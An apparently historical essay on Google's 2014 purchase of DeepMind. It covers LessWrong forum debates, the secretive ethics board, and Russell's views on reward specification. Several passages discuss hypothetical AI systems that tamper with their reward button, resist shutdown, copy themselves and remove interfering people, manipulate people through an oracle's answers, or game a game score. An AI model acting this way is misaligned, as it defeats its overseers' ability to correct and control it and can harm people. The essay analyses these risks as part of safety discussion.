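A commenter in the *Open thread January 25 February 1* had also posted the news, noting that some names familiar to LessWrong users "seem to have just made their fortunes". The commenter had liked Legg's blog and papers and had been sad when he more or less stopped writing to work on his company, but wrote that "one can hardly argue with the results". By "the results" the commenter appears to mean the $400 million, and the comment doesn't mention the Atari work. In another thread, *Huffington Post article on DeepMind requested AI ethics*, a user listed five questions that Legg had declined to take because DeepMind was not speaking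 to the media, none of them about the Atari work.

### What Google might do with DeepMind

The user who wrote the main post saw a pattern: Google had already bought the robotics company Boston Dynamics and several smaller robotics and machine learning firms, had started a company to extend human life, and was now buying "Shane Legg's AGI startup". The user asked whether Google was trying to make *Accelerando* happen, a reference to Charles Stross's science fiction novel about runaway technological change. The user found this purchase more worrying because Google was hiring real experts in machine learning and not only people who predicted that AI was inevitable, and ended by asking whether anyone had had "a polite word with them about not killing all humans by sheer accident".

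The worry depends on DeepMind's people being good enough to matter, but the post gives no technical reason to think they were and doesn't describe anything they had built.

The first commenter to reply was more cheerful, and suggested that if Google bought AGI startups and had their programmers work on smart cars, that might delay unfriendly AI (UFAI), the forum's term for a powerful AI whose goals are bad for people. Another commenter asked why Google wouldn't use DeepMind's talent for AGI, given its resources and long record of technical success. The only answer was "Just nervousness about UFAI". Someone else objected that the argument treated an interest in AGI as a fixed trait of certain programmers, when it might be a response to the market. The first commenter replied that the argument assumed the opposite, because giving programmers other work would achieve nothing if their interest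 in AGI were fixed.

An update in the thread gave this theory slight support. It reported that DeepMind would work under Jeff Dean in Google's search team, which builds a product. But a company can also fund long-term research inside a product group, and nobody offered evidence that Google meant to divert DeepMind from its original aim.

Other commenters were reassured by who was involved. Legg knew about the risks, Tallinn was a major MIRI donor, and both would presumably talk to Google about their fears. Some Google employees posted on LessWrong, though one of them agreed that an average employee was unlikely to influence the company. Peter Norvig, a senior figure at Google, had co-written the leading AI textbook, whose latest edition discussed Friendly AI. One commenter reasoned that if Google's attitude was bad despite Norvig's presence, it was either ignoring him or had counterarguments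 it considered strong, and a polite word from an outsider would make little difference in either case.

A commenter who had met Norvig was surprised by his view. Norvig had apparently predicted that AI wouldn't surpass people by so much that they could no longer "coerce it into not ruining everything". So knowing the argument for AI risk did not guarantee that a person accepted MIRI's version of it. Legg also knew the argument, and he had rejected MIRI's strategy.

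Several people worried about Ray Kurzweil, the futurist Google had hired. He had argued that people would merge with machines and that AGI would therefore not threaten them. One commenter complained that he had never explained how he knew either claim was true. Another went through his forecasts for 2009, such as human and computer musicians routinely playing together, and noted that Kurzweil still described his predictions as mostly accurate.

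Google was interested in general AI before the purchase. A commenter recalled that Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* named only Google as an organisation that might start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly make themselves smarter. Yudkowsky had called Google's work basic research and not an attempt to produce such a system within five years. Another commenter quoted Larry Page, who had said in 2007 that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence". Page said that the perfect search engine could answer any query, and that such an engine would be artificial intelligence.

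One commenter concluded from remarks like these that Google wanted to build a potentially dangerous AI and believed it could keep the system as an Oracle AI that only answered questions. The commenter thought Google also expected true AI to need so much computing power and training data that people could overpower it by force for a long time. The commenter found that expectation partly justified but thought Google was working to remove this protection, because its leaders were committed to creating superhuman AI.

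The oracle reading fits Page's ideal search engine fairly well, but nobody in the thread pointed out that it doesn't fit what DeepMind had published. The Atari program only chose actions, up to 20 times a second, and observed the results.

Commenters argued about whether an oracle would be safe, continuing Karnofsky and Tallinn's debate of 2011. A sceptic described an oracle as a program that takes a question Q and finds the answer A that maximises f(Q, A), a measure of how well the answer fits. People could learn much of f from recorded conversations. Such a program could give a recipe for tea without wanting any tea to exist. The other side replied that this was "basically" a reinforcement learner restricted to text, and that the open question was whether a fairly clever one could still manipulate people through its tea recipes. The sceptic thought designers could easily avoid an extensive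 search for answers with particular effects on the world, because computers are limited and any practical program must narrow its search anyway.

### Whether work on games was progress toward AGI

DeepMind's research came up when somebody recalled a 2012 remark that Google might not even have an AGI team. A commenter replied that they still didn't know of one. They said Kurzweil's group was probably part of Page's long-term AGI ambitions but was working on language at the time. DeepMind, they said, had long-term AGI ambitions too, and "has been working on game AI as an intermediate step". The commenter added that this kind of work was "probably more relevant progress toward AGI than, say, OpenCog".

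This comment is the clearest answer in the thread to whether DeepMind had made progress toward general AI, and it is a cautious yes. The commenter was well informed and knew, for example, that FHI had talked to DeepMind about safety standards. The comment compared DeepMind with Goertzel's OpenCog, which openly aimed at AGI, while DeepMind's published program played seven old video games. The commenter evidently didn't judge a project by how general its stated aim was.

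But the commenter was only comparing DeepMind's work with OpenCog. Someone who thought OpenCog had achieved almost nothing could call DeepMind's work more relevant and still consider AGI very far away. The commenter wrote "game AI" and didn't mention neural networks, reinforcement learning or the paper, so it's unclear whether the method impressed them or just the choice of games as a testing ground. No one replied to the comparison.

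In that week's open thread, a commenter who was reviewing old work for mistakes regretted a 2012 passage that had called two theoretical designs significant developments toward self-improving AI. One was Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reinforcement learner. The other was Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would be an improvement. The commenter no longer thought that either was particularly important progress toward AGI. At least one person in this circle had therefore become less impressed by elegant theory, although the comment doesn't mention DeepMind's alternative.

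The other reference to games in the main thread came from a sceptic about MIRI, who argued that AI researchers should listen to people who had passed some threshold of achievement, such as successful trading software, a popular programming language or an AI project that "plays some game really well for example". The sceptic said Legg's startup was "evidently" above the threshold. The sceptic was treating success at games as proof of competence rather than of progress toward AGI. The comment shows that a person could dismiss MIRI's arguments and still respect DeepMind.

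In a comment that a user copied into the thread, Schmidhuber noted that Legg had been a doctoral student at his laboratory, IDSIA, and that several of its other former members had joined DeepMind. Someone replied that these were, in other words, "the competent AGI researchers", again judging the people rather than the algorithm.

### Whether MIRI had any standing to warn Google

The post's request for a "polite word" irritated some readers. One asked why the writer claimed to understand the risks better than Google's experts, and whether the reason was greater knowledge of AI or greater skill at choosing which experts to believe.

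Another commenter proposed a test in which Google would free its brightest people to talk to MIRI full-time for two weeks. Each would then write a report on whether Google should allow more time, accept MIRI's position and perhaps hire its staff, or ignore MIRI. MIRI could comment on the drafts. The commenter didn't accept MIRI's argument but hoped the test would settle the matter for outsiders.

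A sceptic compared the proposal to asking the best physicists at CERN to spend two weeks with a random self-taught person who claimed that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. "Society can't work this way," the sceptic wrote, arguing that if a risk is real, the most accomplished people are the most likely to worry about it. The proposer answered that many intelligent people believed MIRI, and that its scenarios deserved an independent review, as the collider's safety had received. The sceptic replied that a small fraction of clever people will believe almost anything if enough of them hear it, and that Google's ethics board was the equivalent of the collider review.

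The sceptic's collider comparison also gives some support to the other side, because physicists did investigate the black hole claim. The underlying dispute was about who should pay for checking an unlikely claim with enormous stakes. Two weeks of a few people's time would have cost Google very little. But the cost would add up if every group with an alarming theory could demand the same, so a company needs some way to choose which groups to hear.

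The same commenter also had a theory about why MIRI and most AI researchers disagreed, and explained it with an analogy. Several teams are designing the first nuclear power plants, and one insists that any reactor will explode like a 100-kiloton bomb unless it has an extremely reliable control system. All the other teams' reactors have a negative temperature coefficient, which means that the reaction slows as the reactor heats up, so they can't explode that way. The worried team has left this feature out, so its warning is accurate only for its own design. In the same way, the commenter suggested, MIRI might fear self-improving programs with fixed goals because that was the kind of AI it planned to build.

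This is a better argument than the one about credentials, because it could hold even if everyone at MIRI were brilliant. It depends on whether ordinary machine learning has something like a negative temperature coefficient. Yudkowsky had meant his smiley-face example from October to show that it doesn't.

The person who proposed the two-week test still did not understand why, if MIRI was right, people clever enough to build AGI would fail to see the danger. It seemed improbable to this person that seeing it required luck in coming across the argument, more intelligence than building AGI does, or a long chain of details that only a specialist in AI risk would put together.

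One of the simpler explanations other users suggested was that MIRI's argument sounds like *The Terminator*, so sensible people might reject it before examining it. The critics replied that films about asteroids and global warming hadn't stopped scientists from taking those risks seriously, and that a group of science fiction fans with no record in AI could well have got the idea from films. A defender pointed out that this reply dismissed MIRI's concern for resembling fiction without analysing the alleged danger, as the explanation predicted. He or she conceded that the dismissal might still be correct.

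Another user blamed MIRI's presentation. Yudkowsky often compared AI to a genie that carries out a badly worded wish, and this user considered the comparison worse than useless. The user's own explanation was that a numerical score in some game or task will represent everything the AI wants, though it doesn't represent everything a person wants from life. The user's parents had understood this explanation without any training in computer science. It is close to a description of the Atari program, although the user didn't make the connection.

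A long side debate, which had no bearing on DeepMind, was about whether experts or self-taught outsiders were more likely to worry about a real risk. One participant imagined 100 of each, with 95 of the experts worried and even more of the outsiders, because the outsiders' limited knowledge had led them all to err in the same direction. The sceptic replied that this only moved the improbability into the assumptions. The participant eventually agreed, a rare change of mind in the thread.

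The critic with the most detailed objections to MIRI thought that an AI with the kinds of goals people would actually give it would usually have no reason to take over the world. In reply, a commenter described an AI that only has to compute 1 + 1. It answers 2 but can never be completely certain, so it assigns a tiny probability, such as 0.00000000000000017, to having failed. Its further actions make no difference if it has already succeeded, so it chooses them entirely for the case in which it failed. Its owners will probably give it another goal soon, which would stop it from checking its answer, so it copies itself, removes the people who might interfere, and keeps checking forever.

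The critic called this the most convincing reply so far. The commenter admitted that a programmer could prevent this failure by telling the AI to stop once it reached some level of confidence, but argued that other trivial goals could have similar hidden dangers. However, the example requires an AI that plans across an unlimited future, and DQN, which did no long-term planning, could not reason this way.

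### Reinforcement learning without the Atari program

Nobody in the thread discussed how DeepMind's program worked, though commenters said a good deal about reinforcement learning and neural networks in general. The two remarks about games were a sentence or two each, while there were dozens of comments on Google's motives and MIRI's credentials.

One commenter said that existing AGI designs mostly learned from reward and punishment. Experts, the commenter said, worried about what would happen when an AGI with the values of a pet dog found that it could steal all the biscuits from the kitchen counter without doing any tricks. The commenter thought that current designs could not rapidly improve themselves and that no one could build a dangerous AGI by accident, which contradicts the original post. They thought the danger came from people who planned to build a self-improving system, including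 Legg. If that is right, it makes sense to pay more attention to what Google wanted than to what the Atari program could do.

The sceptic objected that a learning process and the mind it produces can have different goals. For example, evolution "rewarded" people for having children, but people invented birth control. The other commenter accepted this for evolved programs but not for neural networks, claiming there was a mathematical proof that neural networks were reinforcement learners. That claim is too strong, because a neural network can also learn from labelled examples without any reward. Even if a network is trained on rewards, the training rule doesn't determine what a much more capable network would end up pursuing.

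They then considered an AI whose reward comes from a person pressing a button. A clever one would discover that only the physical press mattered, tape the button down and stop anyone from removing the tape. The sceptic asked why it would stop at tape when it could solder the wires, or alter its memory and sense of time so that it had already received all the reward it could ever get. It would then gain nothing by defending itself. The other commenter was persuaded and concluded that rogue reinforcement learners were "dead easy to kill".

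The Q-values from the Atari paper can show what this depends on. Suppose the tampered reward is 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, as in the earlier example. If the program expects that reward whatever happens, the value of every action is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

The program then has no reason to prefer one action to another, or to resist being switched off. But if it still expects the reward to fall to 0 when somebody removes the tape, it has a strong reason to resist, because an action that lets this happen at once is worth about 0 and one that prevents it for good is worth 100. The program is harmless only if its tampering also corrupts its predictions about being stopped. A third commenter recalled that EURISKO, an early AI program, had reportedly interfered with its own reward until its maintainer put the reward function out of its reach. A sufficiently clever AI could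 presumably get around such a barrier.

The commenters were even less worried about neural networks. The one with the biscuit example thought that a self-improving AI would need to represent its beliefs in a form that it could carry over to a new version of itself, which was why "nobody really worries too much" about neural networks improving themselves. The sceptic agreed that neural networks were particularly unlikely to take off suddenly, and expected gradual progress through AIs that annoyed people long before they could threaten them. The sceptic compared such AIs to their own dog, which was whining but couldn't get into the cupboard where its food was. Neither commenter claimed that neural networks could never become intelligent, and the sceptic explicitly imagined an advanced network doing so.

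This reassurance is incomplete, because people can improve a network even if it can't improve itself. In another exchange, a commenter predicted that researchers would immediately use the first general learning systems to help design better ones, including systems that could improve themselves. Legg had also expected people to do much of the scaling up.

Deep learning also came up by name as a possible help with safety. A commenter explained that it learns features from data, and that good features make a goal simpler to express. "Press the button" is an easy instruction for a person because people already have concepts of pressing and of buttons. A program with exactly the same concepts as a person could do what the person meant, and the commenter equated such a program with a Friendly AI. The commenter used the human brain as an example and not DQN, although DQN was an obvious choice because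 it had learned its own features from raw pixels.

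## The ethics board: hopes, doubts and what became of it

The LessWrong commenters were arguing about hypothetical machines. The ethics board was the only practical safety measure reported in connection with the sale, and at first the evidence for it came from two unnamed people.

On the evening of 26 January 2014, The Information published a short bulletin by Amir Efrati reporting that Google had agreed to set up a board to make sure nobody abused the technology. Efrati attributed the claim to "two people familiar with the deal". According to the headline, Google was creating the board, but the text described only an agreement to create one.

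### Who confirmed the board, and when

Bosker (2014) repeated the claim in the Huffington Post on 29 January, in *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction*, and wrote that the outlet had confirmed it. That made the claim more credible, though "confirmed" can mean only that one more anonymous source agreed. She also called the board "soon-to-be-created", so it was still a plan three days after the first report.

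She opened with Legg's remark, in his 2011 answers to Kruel, that human extinction would probably occur "eventually" and that technology would likely play a part. She thought this sounded more like "a ranting survivalist" than a prize-winning computer scientist. But "eventually" could mean any length of time, so the remark has little bearing on AI. She also quoted a more relevant answer, in which Legg ranked AI as the century's greatest risk.

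Other writers then connected Legg's opinions with the board. The University of Wisconsin's Center for Journalism Ethics wrote in *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* that DeepMind had stipulated the board, and understood Bosker to be suggesting Legg's outlook as a possible motive. That is plausible, but an old interview can't show what DeepMind's negotiators said to Google.

The two news reports also described the board's purpose differently. Efrati wrote about preventing abuse, which suggests people using an obedient system for bad ends, while Bosker wrote about developing the technology safely, which also covers accidents caused by well-meaning people. MIRI was mostly worried about such accidents. A board that looked only for abuse could approve a system that was secure against criminals but had the wrong goals.

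MIRI was careful about the reports. In its 17 February newsletter (MIRI, 2014), its director, Muehlhauser, mentioned "Google's new AI ethics board" in his opening lines but called its creation "rumored" further down. The Huffington Post article had appeared more than two weeks earlier and MIRI had friends at DeepMind, but Muehlhauser apparently either could not confirm the news himself or did not feel free to do so.

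Hassabis discussed the board later in 2014, in a Technology Review interview that 9to5Google quoted. The interviewer wrote that Hassabis "is setting up" an ethics board inside Google to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI. Hassabis said it was something people at Google needed to be aware of. "We're still playing Atari games currently," he said, laughing. "But we are on the first rungs of the ladder."

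By the end of the year, one of DeepMind's founders had confirmed that there would be a board. The interview is also relevant to whether deep reinforcement learning was a step toward general AI, because Hassabis placed the Atari games among the early steps.

The interviewer went further and called the board a strong indicator that Hassabis expected swift progress toward a powerful new form of AI. That seems too strong. Legg had been worried about advanced AI since at least 2009, and Tallinn since at least 2011, long before a DeepMind program beat anyone at Breakout. If DeepMind's leaders would have asked for a board whether or not the Atari program worked, an outsider can learn almost nothing about the program from their request. The request does suggest that they thought general AI was possible and that Google might one day own it.

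### What supporters hoped for

An undated news item from the Future of Humanity Institute reported that Stuart Armstrong, one of its researchers, had "lauded" Google's decision in a broadcast. The institute called the board a positive step that addressed the risks of continuing improvements in AI. Armstrong was also concerned about AI's short-term effects, especially rapid job losses and effective mass surveillance.

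These worries are odd coming from Armstrong, whose main subject was superintelligence. MIRI had commissioned an ebook from him about what happens when machines become smarter than humans, and it came out that same winter. He may have chosen examples that suited a general audience, or he may have been asked about jobs. The item doesn't mention the Atari program or claim that DeepMind's research had brought general AI nearer.

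Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, reacted in nearly the same way. In a press report on the Oxford Martin School's website, he called the board "a very good thing" and said people needed to talk about some short-term issues. He was less worried than Armstrong about employment, since new technologies had often created jobs as well as eliminating them, but he thought the effects were very hard to predict.

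Muehlhauser gave the closest thing to an official MIRI reaction in his newsletter, where he described the purchase and the rumoured board as the big AI news of the previous month. He wrote that Legg, whose doctoral thesis was on machine superintelligence, took AI risks "quite seriously". He added that Legg was far from the only safety-conscious person at DeepMind, but had written the most about safety.

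Muehlhauser also mentioned that Legg had written about strategies for funding safe AGI, presumably in the 2009 blog post that criticised the Institute's strategy. Muehlhauser didn't bring up that criticism, and he seems to have been pleased that people who took the danger seriously were now inside Google, even if they disagreed with MIRI about what to do.

Muehlhauser's paragraph contains nothing about reinforcement learning, neural networks or games. It appeared in a list headed "Other Updates", between notices of a lecture in Cambridge and an essay contest. MIRI's first newsletter after the sale covered DeepMind as news about people and institutions, as most of LessWrong had. A newsletter is a poor place for technical judgments, so the omission doesn't show that he thought little of the Atari result.

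The most hopeful reading came from the LessWrong user who posted a link to the Huffington Post article. Legg, Tallinn and others at DeepMind seemed to this user to have "leveraged the acquisition" to move the conversation about Friendly AI to a higher level, quite possibly the highest level at Google. Some of the excitement was about the forum's own visibility. The user thought the Huffington Post was the most prominent publication to have linked to LessWrong so far, and replies pointed out that a blog connected to the New York Times had also linked to Legg's interview and that The Economist had written about the subject. At least one reader thought the link belonged in the open thread rather than in its own post.

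Some parts of this user's claim have better support than others. An update on LessWrong cited a report that DeepMind had made the board a condition of the deal, so the founders probably used the sale as leverage. Google's top management was also involved, if Re/code was right that Larry Page led the purchase. But nobody reported that the two sides had discussed Friendly AI in MIRI's sense. They could have agreed on an ethics board after talking only about weapons and privacy.

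The user may also have credited the wrong people. According to a 2026 LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, Suleyman was the most eager of the company's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. The reviewer described him as consistently focused on "some medium to large risks" from AI but lacking the political skill to be effective. This account is second-hand and was written 12 years after the event. But LessWrong's users in 2014 were bound to notice Legg and Tallinn, whom they knew from the forum's own debates, and they hardly mentioned Suleyman. If he was the main force behind the board, the forum's ideas had less to do with its origins than the hopeful reading implies, although Legg may well have supported it for his own reasons.

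### Whether there was anything for a board to do

Some machine learning researchers were annoyed by the news. One told Re/code that an ethics board looked like "self-aggrandizement", which people in the field already worried about. The researcher thought the field was "a hell of a long way" from needing to worry about the ethics of AI.

This is partly a judgment about progress. The researcher presumably knew what neural networks could do in January 2014 and didn't think it came close to requiring a board. On this view, the board did harm by making the field look more powerful than it was. Exaggerated promises about AI had led to disappointment and lost funding more than once, so a researcher had reason to dislike hype regardless of whether general AI was possible.

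The main LessWrong post about the sale introduced the quotation with "predictably". Its author replied that AI systems already flew planes, drove trains and piloted drones armed with missiles. One commenter thought it far-fetched to worry about the ethics of a control board that calculates how to move a plane's flaps or how far to open a throttle, but was much more worried about drones that could fire without a human decision.

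The commenter's distinction is useful because it doesn't depend on how intelligent a system is. An autopilot needs little ethical review because people have already chosen the destination, while a drone that picks its own targets makes a decision people would normally be held responsible for. The Atari program chose its own actions, but only in a game, so by this test it didn't need a board either.

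Another commenter imagined a harder case: a search engine gets many questions whose answers depend on one another, such as requests for directions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 drivers ask for the quickest way across a river. The bridge takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, and the tunnel always takes 15 minutes. If the engine sends everybody over the bridge because an empty bridge is quicker, the crossing takes 20 minutes. If it sends 500 each way, both routes take 15.

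The engine can lower the average slightly further by sending only 250 cars over the bridge. Crossing it then takes 12.5 minutes, and the average over all 1,000 drivers falls to about 14.4. But the 750 drivers in the tunnel asked for their own quickest route and got a slower one. The engine is now slowing some drivers down to speed others up, although all it does is answer questions. The commenter also imagined such an engine sending drivers to a more congested road so that an ambulance could get through, which might save a life.

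The commenter called this a "self-agentizing tool", taking the word "tool" from Karnofsky's side of his debate with Tallinn about oracles. In the traffic example, drivers carry out the engine's answers themselves, so nobody has to attach Tallinn's "master" program. The engine directs the traffic because so many drivers follow its answers. Google already had products that gave directions, so a board might have had real questions of this kind to consider long before anybody built general AI.

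A third commenter suspected that the board existed for "more prosaic reasons". Google might want someone to make sure that people searching for medical advice didn't get results favouring the drug companies that paid it. That would make the board's job closer to "don't bias the results" than to "don't eat the world". The commenter later read the founders' statements about AI risk but still expected the board to spend its time on ordinary matters, whatever its theoretical justification.

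The founders could have been sincere even if that forecast was right. A permanent committee needs something to discuss at its meetings, and in 2014 that was more likely to be Google's search results than superintelligence, which did not exist.

### Whether Google would have to listen

Legg could have cleared some of this up, but he had declined to answer five questions that a LessWrong user, apparently Kruel, prepared as a follow-up to the 2011 interview. The user wanted to ask whether Legg's opinion of the risks had changed, whether he could comment on the board, how far people at DeepMind and Google agreed with MIRI's general position, and whether Google would create a general AI.

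A sixth question in the same thread was the most practical. It was how much influence the board would actually have, and whether DeepMind could take back commercial rights and intellectual property if Google ignored or sidelined the board. Such a term, known as a clawback provision, would have let the board threaten Google with the loss of what it had paid for.

One person replied that they would not count on a clause like that to enforce anything "with Google's army of lawyers". They added that the board might get one of Google's founders, Larry Page or Sergey Brin, personally involved, which could make "a huge difference".

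Nobody in the thread also raised the difficulty that a clawback works only if someone has both the right and the will to demand it. By the time the news broke, the founders had left DeepMind's board of directors, and a director with a Google address had joined it. If the right to reclaim the technology belonged to DeepMind as a company, Google's appointees might have had to decide whether to use it against Google. A serious clause would need to give that right to somebody outside Google's control.

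Another user had gathered that Brin was the one who chiefly cared about ethical issues, but that he was busy with the experimental projects at Google X. Page and the chairman, Eric Schmidt, seemed to care less. The user therefore didn't expect the board to matter unless DeepMind became part of Google X. DeepMind soon went to Jeff Dean in the search team instead, which by the user's reasoning meant the board was unlikely to matter. That reasoning relied on hearsay about the three men, though, and Re/code's report that Page had led the purchase suggests he was at least interested in the company.

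Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, saw a more modest role for an ethics board, one that would not require a clawback. He told Re/code that a board should merely raise issues that software designers might not consider, a remark that Stanford CIS reproduced under the title *More on DeepMind*.

Some boards in the industry make binding decisions, while others only give advice. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* cites Meta's Oversight Board as an example of the first kind, with binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft's AETHER committee only advises the company's leaders. In 2014, nobody outside Google and DeepMind knew which kind of board Google had promised.

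Secrecy is a serious problem for an advisory board. The board can't order anyone to stop, so much of its influence depends on the company's fear that people will find out if it ignores good advice. If nobody knows who the members are or what they recommended, the company can ignore them without consequences. A secret board with binding powers could still stop a project, although outsiders couldn't tell whether it ever did.

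Lin and the philosopher Evan Selinger wrote about the board's secrecy in a Forbes essay, *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*. Although Muehlhauser was pleased about DeepMind's people, he called the essay the best coverage he had seen and linked to it in MIRI's newsletter.

### What outsiders learned from 2015 to 2017

Later accounts mention only one meeting of the board, in 2015, at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. If it never met again, its members could have heard a presentation and given their opinions, but they can't have supervised much, since DeepMind was starting new research all the time.

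In the spring of 2016, Hassabis gave Technology Review a few details for its profile *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The internal board consisted of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and he expected to disclose their names "shortly". He was also trying to assemble a similar external board that several computing companies would share.

The list doesn't mention computer scientists. A board without them could judge whether a contract was fair or a use was acceptable, but it would have to rely on DeepMind's own staff to tell it whether a learning system was likely to behave differently outside the laboratory. Yudkowsky had spent much of the October 2013 conversation on that problem.

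Hassabis thought DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethical advice when planning experiments. "We're nowhere near anything we would be worried about," he said. He described the board as more about "getting everyone up to speed". He also noted with satisfaction that the physicist Stephen Hawking had, since the two met, stopped warning that AI could wipe out humanity.

Hassabis and the researcher who had complained to Re/code two years earlier both thought dangerous AI was a long way off, but they disagreed about whether a board was useful in the meantime. The case for starting early is that people need time to learn the subject and that a company will find it easier to accept limits before it has something valuable to protect. Legg's fear in 2011 of a late panic also supports starting early. The case against is that a board with nothing to decide gets no practice, and that people may feel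 safer because it exists.

The remark also corrects the more excited interpretations of the sale. By DeepMind's own account in 2016, after the Atari work and much else, the founder who had described those games as early steps did not think the company was anywhere near building dangerous AI, though he had an interest in sounding calm.

DeepMind and Google did not publish the board members' names. In December 2016 Nature World News (2016) reported that academics and journalists had asked the companies who was on the board, and that Suleyman had kept silent although he said he wanted the information to be public. It isn't clear what was stopping him. Google may have objected, the members may have wanted privacy, or there may have been no working board by then.

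The Guardian looked into the question in 2017, three years after the sale. In October of that year DeepMind opened a research group to study how AI would affect society. According to The Verge Today's *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017), its researchers would work in parallel with DeepMind's product developers and would not help make the products. The original board remained "shrouded in mystery". The new group was more open than the board, but its purpose was research, and nothing in the article suggests it could stop a project.

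By then DeepMind had already had a real ethical failure. Under a 2015 deal with three London hospitals, it processed the medical data of 1.6 million patients. Britain's data watchdog ruled in 2017 that the arrangement was illegal because nobody had told the patients about this use of their data. DeepMind said it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS" (the National Health Service) and of the rules on patient data. It hired new independent reviewers to examine future deals.

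The LessWrong commenter who had expected mundane problems was right about the type of problem, and even about the field, medicine. The case involved consent and privacy, and DeepMind could have made the same mistake with ordinary database software. But the commenter had also expected the board to handle such matters, and there is no public sign that it did. The board might have discussed the hospital deal in private and approved it, or never have heard of it. DeepMind hired new reviewers afterwards, which suggests that whatever review it had before was not enough.

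### Control of a future AGI

In March 2019, more than five years after the ethics board was set up, Google announced an external advisory council of eight people from academia and public policy. Shead (2019) pointed out in the Forbes article *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council* that the 2014 board was still secret. The new council did badly because its members were public, and Schuett counts it among the failures of such bodies because of the resistance it met. A company that watched this happen could easily conclude that keeping the names secret was safer, even though secrecy makes a board's advice easier to ignore.

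That same year, 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* reported that DeepMind would keep control of any AGI it built rather than pass it to its parent company. If this is accurate, the founders had won stronger terms than the LessWrong users expected. Those users had asked about clawing technology back from Google after a breach, but under this arrangement the most important technology would never go to Google.

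But the arrangement would apply only once somebody decided that a system was an AGI, and that could be very hard to agree on. Legg had named a game-learning machine as a milestone in 2011, but he saw even that as only a sign of getting close. If DeepMind built such a machine, its researchers might say that AGI had arrived while Google's lawyers said that it was a clever game player. Google would have a large financial incentive to prefer the lawyers' description, and it would already own everything DeepMind had made before AGI.

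As a subsidiary, DeepMind would also find it difficult to control something against Google's wishes, even with a perfectly drafted agreement. Google paid DeepMind's staff and ran the data centres, and it could close projects, move people to other teams or cut the budget.

DeepMind apparently wanted more protection than it had, because it negotiated with Google for greater independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. The Verge Today's *Deepmind google independence tensions negotiations wsj report* gives two sources of tension, money and ethical oversight. DeepMind's research had improved the battery life of Android phones and cut energy costs in Google's data centres, but the financial benefit was unclear. DeepMind's losses reached £477 million in 2019, more than the £400 million Google had reportedly paid for the company. Google could hardly give the laboratory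 anything like non-profit status and still expect a return on that much spending.

The 2021 account gave yet another version of the board's purpose, describing it as a promise to ensure that Google always deployed the technology fairly. The board's exact nature, scope and membership were still unclear.

This evidence favors the people who doubted that Google could be made to listen. The hopeful LessWrong user was right that DeepMind's founders had leverage, since they got Google to accept a condition that few sellers would have thought of. But their leverage was greatest before they signed, when Facebook was also interested and they could still refuse to sell. By the time of the independence talks, Google owned the company and covered its losses. DeepMind later got a committee with some visible influence, the Institutional Review Committee. It oversees DeepMind's human rights policy, and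 Schuett credits it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. However, it reviews what DeepMind does with a finished system, a much narrower job than risk writers had hoped the 2014 board would do.

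## How risk researchers discussed learning agents later in 2014

In the months after the sale, several well-informed people discussed the dangers of agents that learn from rewards, mostly without mentioning DeepMind. Outsiders knew very little about the ethics board in 2014, but they didn't need that knowledge to discuss these dangers.

### Stuart Russell on defining a reward

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the leading AI textbook with Google's Peter Norvig. About a month after the sale, he talked about AI risk with Alexander Berger of GiveWell and Jacob Steinhardt, who had taken part in MIRI's October conversation. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) is a summary of his main points, not a transcript.

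Russell thought progress had accelerated rapidly in many parts of AI and that the risks needed attention now. A few years earlier, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had concluded that the technology was too far off to be a concern yet. Russell thought the case for waiting was weaker than it had been five or ten years before.

DeepMind and Atari don't appear in the notes. Russell may have brought them up in conversation, but his argument hardly depends on them. He was describing a trend across the field, and DeepMind's result would have been one more example of it. He also pointed out that a company could gain billions of dollars from a marginal improvement in an algorithm.

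In January, a sceptic on LessWrong had argued that if the risk from AI were real, the most accomplished people would be the most likely to worry about it. Russell was very accomplished and did worry about it. He thought most of his colleagues didn't because they associated the subject with science fiction, took warnings as an attack on their field, and had more immediate problems to work on. He suggested that about a dozen researchers meet for a week or two to work out a technical framework for studying the risks.

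Russell's point about values was the most relevant to systems like DeepMind's. One way to give an AI a goal is to write a utility function, a formula that scores each possible outcome, but it is unclear how to write one that never leads to unacceptable decisions. Russell pointed out that reinforcement learning, in which the designer can "teach" the machine by rewarding it when it does well, still requires someone to define the condition under which the machine gets the reward.

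A simplified submarine game with made-up scores shows the difficulty. The designer mainly wants the program to save divers, so carrying one to the surface earns 50 points and shooting an enemy earns 20. But a rescue takes ten seconds and shooting an enemy takes two. In ten seconds the program can earn 50 points from one rescue or 5 × 20 = 100 from shooting, so it learns to leave the divers in the water. Under DeepMind's rule of counting every gain as +1, it would earn 5 points from shooting and 1 from a rescue in the same time.

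The designer could raise the reward for rescuing a diver to 150. That works until the program learns that it is rewarded again for picking up a diver who has fallen back into the water, and it spends the rest of the game rescuing the same diver. Each correction is another attempt to specify exactly what the designer wants, which the designer had hoped to avoid.

DeepMind did not have to decide what its agent should aim for, because the makers of the Atari games had already defined the score. Nobody has defined a score for most things people care about, so the results in the Atari paper, though impressive, are not evidence against Russell.

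A person could hand out the rewards instead of writing a rule. But then the program is rewarded when the person approves, and a capable program might find it easier to fool the person than to do the work. The notes don't discuss inverse reinforcement learning, the alternative that Steinhardt had described in October. Russell thought child-rearing was the only readily available model for teaching a machine to behave sensibly among people, and that it was a very open question whether its principles would carry over.

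He also thought Bostrom's "paperclip argument" applied to both approaches. In that argument, a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, because its goal gives no weight to anything else. DQN was far too limited to do this, but a designer who trains a stronger system on a simple reward would have the same problem on a larger scale.

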